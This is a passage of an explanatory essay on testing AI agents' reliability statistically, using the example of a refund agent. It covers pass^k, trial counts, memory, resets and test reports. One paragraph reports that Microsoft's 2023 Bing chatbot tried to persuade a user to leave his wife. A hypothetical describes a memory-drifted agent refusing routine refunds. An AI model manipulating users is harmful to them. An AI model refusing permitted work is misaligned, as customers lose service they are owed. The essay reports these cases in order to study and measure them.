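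A shop that already has an agent can also let a new one build up a history from live traffic. Strigini and Littlewood describe running a new control system alongside the old one, where the new system receives the same inputs but doesn't control the plant. Similarly, a new refund agent could read every message, write its own notes and send its payments to a simulated bank. Customers would still be responding to the old agent, so the new agent's notes would become less realistic as the two agents' replies diverged.

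A tester can check an artificial state by comparing it with real ones. If engineers know how a spacecraft's pointing errors vary, Strigini and Littlewood would check that the simulated errors vary in the same way. For an agent, the tester could compare artificial and real notes by their number, their length and how often they contradict the shop's account. A good match only shows that the artificial notes resemble the real ones in the features compared.

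The number of aged states also matters. If one memory in 20 contains something harmful, a tester who saves ten memories and runs 1,000 tasks from each has a 60% chance of having saved no harmful ones. The tester needs 59 separately aged memories to bring that chance below 5%.

A tester who knows which situations are dangerous can include more of them and correct for the extra cases afterwards. In a test of 1,000 refund requests, about 20 will be repeats. If the agent has no note for one refund in 25, there is a 44% chance that all 20 repeats go well. Suppose the tester instead includes 200 repeats and finds eight double payments, a failure rate of 4%. Multiplying this by the real share of repeats, 2%, gives their contribution to the pfd, which is 0.0008 as before. Strigini and Littlewood warn that this method can do more harm than good if the tester's hunch about where failures occur is wrong.

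### Repeating one task and working through many

Benchmarks for agents often run the same task several times. τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop, uses a measure called pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds in all of $k$ separate attempts at a task. With $T$ tasks and $p_t$ for the probability of success on task $t$,

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

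The probability that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task, pass^5, is 80% for an agent that always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, but only 33% for one that solves every task 80% of the time. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts, so a single lucky success counts as a pass.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of consistency for 15 models, the latest of them from May 2026. They ran each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeeded, their consistency score is the average of

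$$(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

The score is 1 when all five runs agree. Scores were low for all the models, so agents often failed tasks that they had solved in another run. However, the scores are slightly too high because five runs can agree by chance. An agent with a 0.5 probability of success in each run of every task would score 0.2 on average, although the formula gives 0 when exactly half the runs succeed.

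These repeated runs reveal little about memory, because the agent starts afresh each time. Every τ-bench task has its own customer, policy rules and database, and Rabanser and colleagues ran each task in an isolated simulation. They also used GAIA, whose questions require web searches, calculations and reading files. For GAIA, the agent had access to the live web, which testers cannot reset. In the set-up they describe, no memory carries over between tasks, and the agent had up to five minutes for each τ-bench task and ten for each GAIA task. They list reliability over sessions of several hours or days as an open problem that existing benchmarks are too short to test.

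Attempts that each begin with an unrefunded order can't reveal a double payment, no matter how high the refund agent's pass^k is. A series of tasks can reveal one if the agent keeps its memory throughout and some requests repeat earlier ones.

Such a series should differ in each trial. If all 299 trials contain the same 200 tasks in the same order, the tester has repeated one long task 299 times. Experiments on memory have so far used few independent histories. For example, when Wang, Panaganti and Zhou compared memory designs, they built only three memories for each combination of design, model and setting.

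Repeating tasks doesn't make up for having few of them. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because an earlier study had found errors such as wrong reference answers in the other 24. Running each task five times gives 130 runs but only 26 input cases. Even if an agent succeeded in every run, and the tasks were a random sample of real requests, the tester could be 95% confident only that the agent fails on fewer than 11% of requests.

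### How many trials a claim takes

To show with 95% confidence that the pfd is below 1%, a tester needs a test that a system with a pfd of 1% would pass at most 5% of the time. Since

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

299 independent trials without a failure are enough. (Ladkin rounds this to 300.) A tester who wants to allow one failure needs 473 trials, because

$$0.99^{473} + 473 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{472} \approx 0.0498$$

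The tester has to choose between these plans before starting. Suppose someone plans 299 trials, sees one failure and then continues to 473. A system with a pfd of 1% could pass either by succeeding in all of the first 299 trials or by failing once in those and never in the next 174. Its chance of passing is about 7.6%, so the confidence is only 92.4%.

If each trial is a 30-day deployment with 200 tasks, 299 trials require 59,800 task runs. If all of them succeed, the test shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of deployments contain any failure. The bound on the share of tasks that fail is less certain, because task runs in the same deployment are not independent. It would be 0.005% if they were independent, but 1% in the worst case, where a deployment that goes wrong fails on all 200 tasks. The true bound lies somewhere between these figures, and a test without failures can't show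 where.

Stronger claims soon become expensive to support. The table uses invented figures of one minute and 10p for each run of a task, and covers the case where no trial fails.

| Share of deployments with a failure, at most | Trials | Tasks | Time on one machine | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 59,800 | 42 days | £6,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 599,000 | 14 months | £60,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 6 million | 11 years | £600,000 |
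| 0.0001% | 3 million | 600 million | 1,140 years | £60 million |

Using 100 machines would divide the time by 100 but leave the cost the same. The refund agent in the larger shop handles 200 requests a day, or 6,000 in 30 days, so its figures would be 30 times higher.

Two papers from 1993 are about the limits of such testing for software that controls aircraft and other life-critical systems. Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. If it only just meets this target, the first failure will take about 1.1 million years of testing to appear on one copy, or 114 years on 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement did not help. In one example, their model predicted that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

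They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected time is 1.1 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives one a month. They add that such systems usually take longer to process each input, and that somebody has to check every answer. An agent that handles 200 tasks a month receives them rarely enough to benefit, so the tests in the first rows of the table are feasible.

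Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about a wider range of evidence, including models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining different kinds of evidence supports somewhat stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims this strong. They were responding to requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour or per cycle, as they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). A shop that can tolerate a wrong refund in 1% of deployments needs far less reliability than that, but an agent whose mistakes could kill people might need something close to it.

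### An agent without a fixed set of demands

All these numbers hold only if the trials come from the operational profile. Rabanser and colleagues object that an AI agent has no such profile because it may encounter any web page, tool or instruction, so there is "no fixed demand distribution against which to integrate a failure rate". They add that people disagree about what counts as an agent's failure, and that the agent's surroundings keep changing. They therefore measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately instead of estimating the probability of failure in use. They present this as a first step until the field can define failures and operating conditions properly.

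The objection is strong for a general assistant that anyone can ask for anything. But a benchmark average has the same problem, even if nobody calls its weights a profile. Averaging over 26 tasks gives each a weight of 1/26, and there is no reason to think that real customers' requests follow that distribution.

One reply is to limit the claim. The shop could let the agent handle only refunds of up to £100, in English, for orders in its own records, and send everything else to a person. The tester then needs a profile only for those refunds, plus a test of whether the agent hands the other requests to a person. The claim can also have an end date, after which the shop has to test again.

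Another reply is to test each kind of demand separately. Strigini and Littlewood call the distribution of inputs within one mode of operation a subprofile. With $m$ for the mode,

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_m P(m)\, \text{pfd}_m$$

Suppose the agent fails on 0.2% of routine requests, 4% of repeats and 6% of disputes. In a shop where these make up 95%, 2% and 3% of requests, its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.45%. In a shop where they make up 70%, 10% and 20%, it is 1.74%. Even if a new shop's mix is unknown, the agent's pfd there will be between 0.2% and 6%.

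This works only if the agent is as reliable within each mode in the new shop as it was in the test. Memory can make that untrue. For example, an agent that handles many disputes may fill its notes with advice about suspicious customers and then start refusing routine refunds. The tester should therefore run whole deployments with a few different mixes of modes and check whether the failure rate for routine requests stays the same.

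A shop may also want separate figures for each place where it uses the agent. Strigini and Littlewood would accept an average over all installations for predicting total losses, but not for licensing a particular dangerous plant. A chain of shops could likewise use an average to budget for wrong refunds, but the average wouldn't show whether one shop had far more of them than the others.

Monitoring can show when a claim no longer applies, but failures are often too rare to reveal this. If the small shop's mix changes from the first of the two above to the second, the expected number of failures in 30 days rises from about 0.9 to 3.5. But even without any change, about one deployment in 16 would have three or more failures. The number of disputes in 30 days rises from six to 40, which the shop could notice within a week. Monitoring the demands and the size of the agent's memory can therefore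 give an earlier warning than counting failures, though it won't reveal a change in something that isn't measured.

### Agents that never fully reset

Many agents have no equivalent of the small shop's monthly reset, and some also share one memory among all their users. If a customer persuades such an agent that the shop always accepts late returns, the agent may store this as a rule and apply it to everyone. A test with 299 customers who share that memory is therefore one trial, not 299. To run more trials, a tester needs more copies of the whole system, each with its own memory and simulated customers.

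If only one such agent exists, the tester can save its present state and run 299 simulated months from it, each with different customers and fresh random draws. If none of them contains a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the real agent has less than a 1% chance of failing in the next 30 days, provided that the simulation is realistic. This result doesn't apply to agents in other shops, and the tester must repeat the test every month because the agent's memory will have changed. The saved state must also be complete, which is difficult to ensure. Rabanser and colleagues note that it is unclear what a sufficient checkpoint must contain, including whether it needs the full conversation, a summary or an explicit record of the agent's plans.

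The developer can also introduce resets on purpose. Microsoft's 2023 preview of its Bing chatbot behaved strangely in long conversations. In one, it tried to persuade a user to leave his wife. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Microsoft responded by limiting conversations, at first to five replies. The limit restricted how far a conversation could drift, but also prevented users from working on anything that took longer.

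A reset has a cost whenever it deletes something the agent still needs. Suppose the shop deletes the refund agent's notes every $D$ days, where $D$ is at least 3. Customers who repeat a request do so three days later, so the reset comes between the two requests in $3/D$ of cases, and the agent then pays twice. Suppose also that old notes confuse the agent, and that the probability of a failure from this cause rises by 0.0001 with each day since the reset. Leaving aside notes that the agent never wrote, the pfd is roughly

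$$0.02 \times \frac{3}{D} + 0.00005\,D$$

The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is about 0.9% with a weekly reset, mostly because of deleted notes, and about 1.8% with a yearly reset, mostly because of old notes. The best interval is 35 days, which gives a pfd of about 0.35%.

The shop could avoid most of this trade-off by letting the agent look up past refunds in the shop's account, which the reset doesn't erase. The shop could then delete the agent's free-text notes every night without causing double payments. The agent would still lose anything recorded only in those notes, such as a promise to call a customer back.

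An error can persist even if each note is deleted after 30 days, because the agent may already have copied it into a newer note. A tester who chooses this less drastic option would have to check how often such copying happens before treating deployments 30 days apart as independent.

### What a test report should state

A reader can't interpret "the agent succeeded in 99% of trials" without knowing what a trial was. The same applies to the other choices that the tester made. For the small shop, a report might state:

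| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Trial | 30 simulated days with 200 tasks. Each trial has its own series of tasks. |
| Starting state | The agent has no notes, and the shop's account contains 500 orders without refunds. |
| Reset | Before each trial, the tester restores the conversation, notes, files and simulated account. The tester cannot check the model supplier's caches. |
| User model | A language model plays the customers. One request in 50 repeats an earlier one after three days, as in the shop's logs from last year. |
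| Failure rule | A trial fails if the agent makes a payment that breaks the shop's refund rules, or leaves a request unanswered for five days. A program checks this against the payment records. |
| Counting rule | The main result is the number of trials with at least one failure. The report also gives the number of wrong payments. The tester fixed the number of trials at 299 in advance and lists any discarded runs with reasons. |
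| Version | The report names the model, instructions, tools and memory software, and gives the dates of the test. |

The version has to include more than the model's name because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, even a small change to an agent's instructions can alter its behaviour. If the agent rewrites its own instructions or lessons as it works, the report should include a copy of them as they were at the start of the trials and say whether the agent could change them during a trial.
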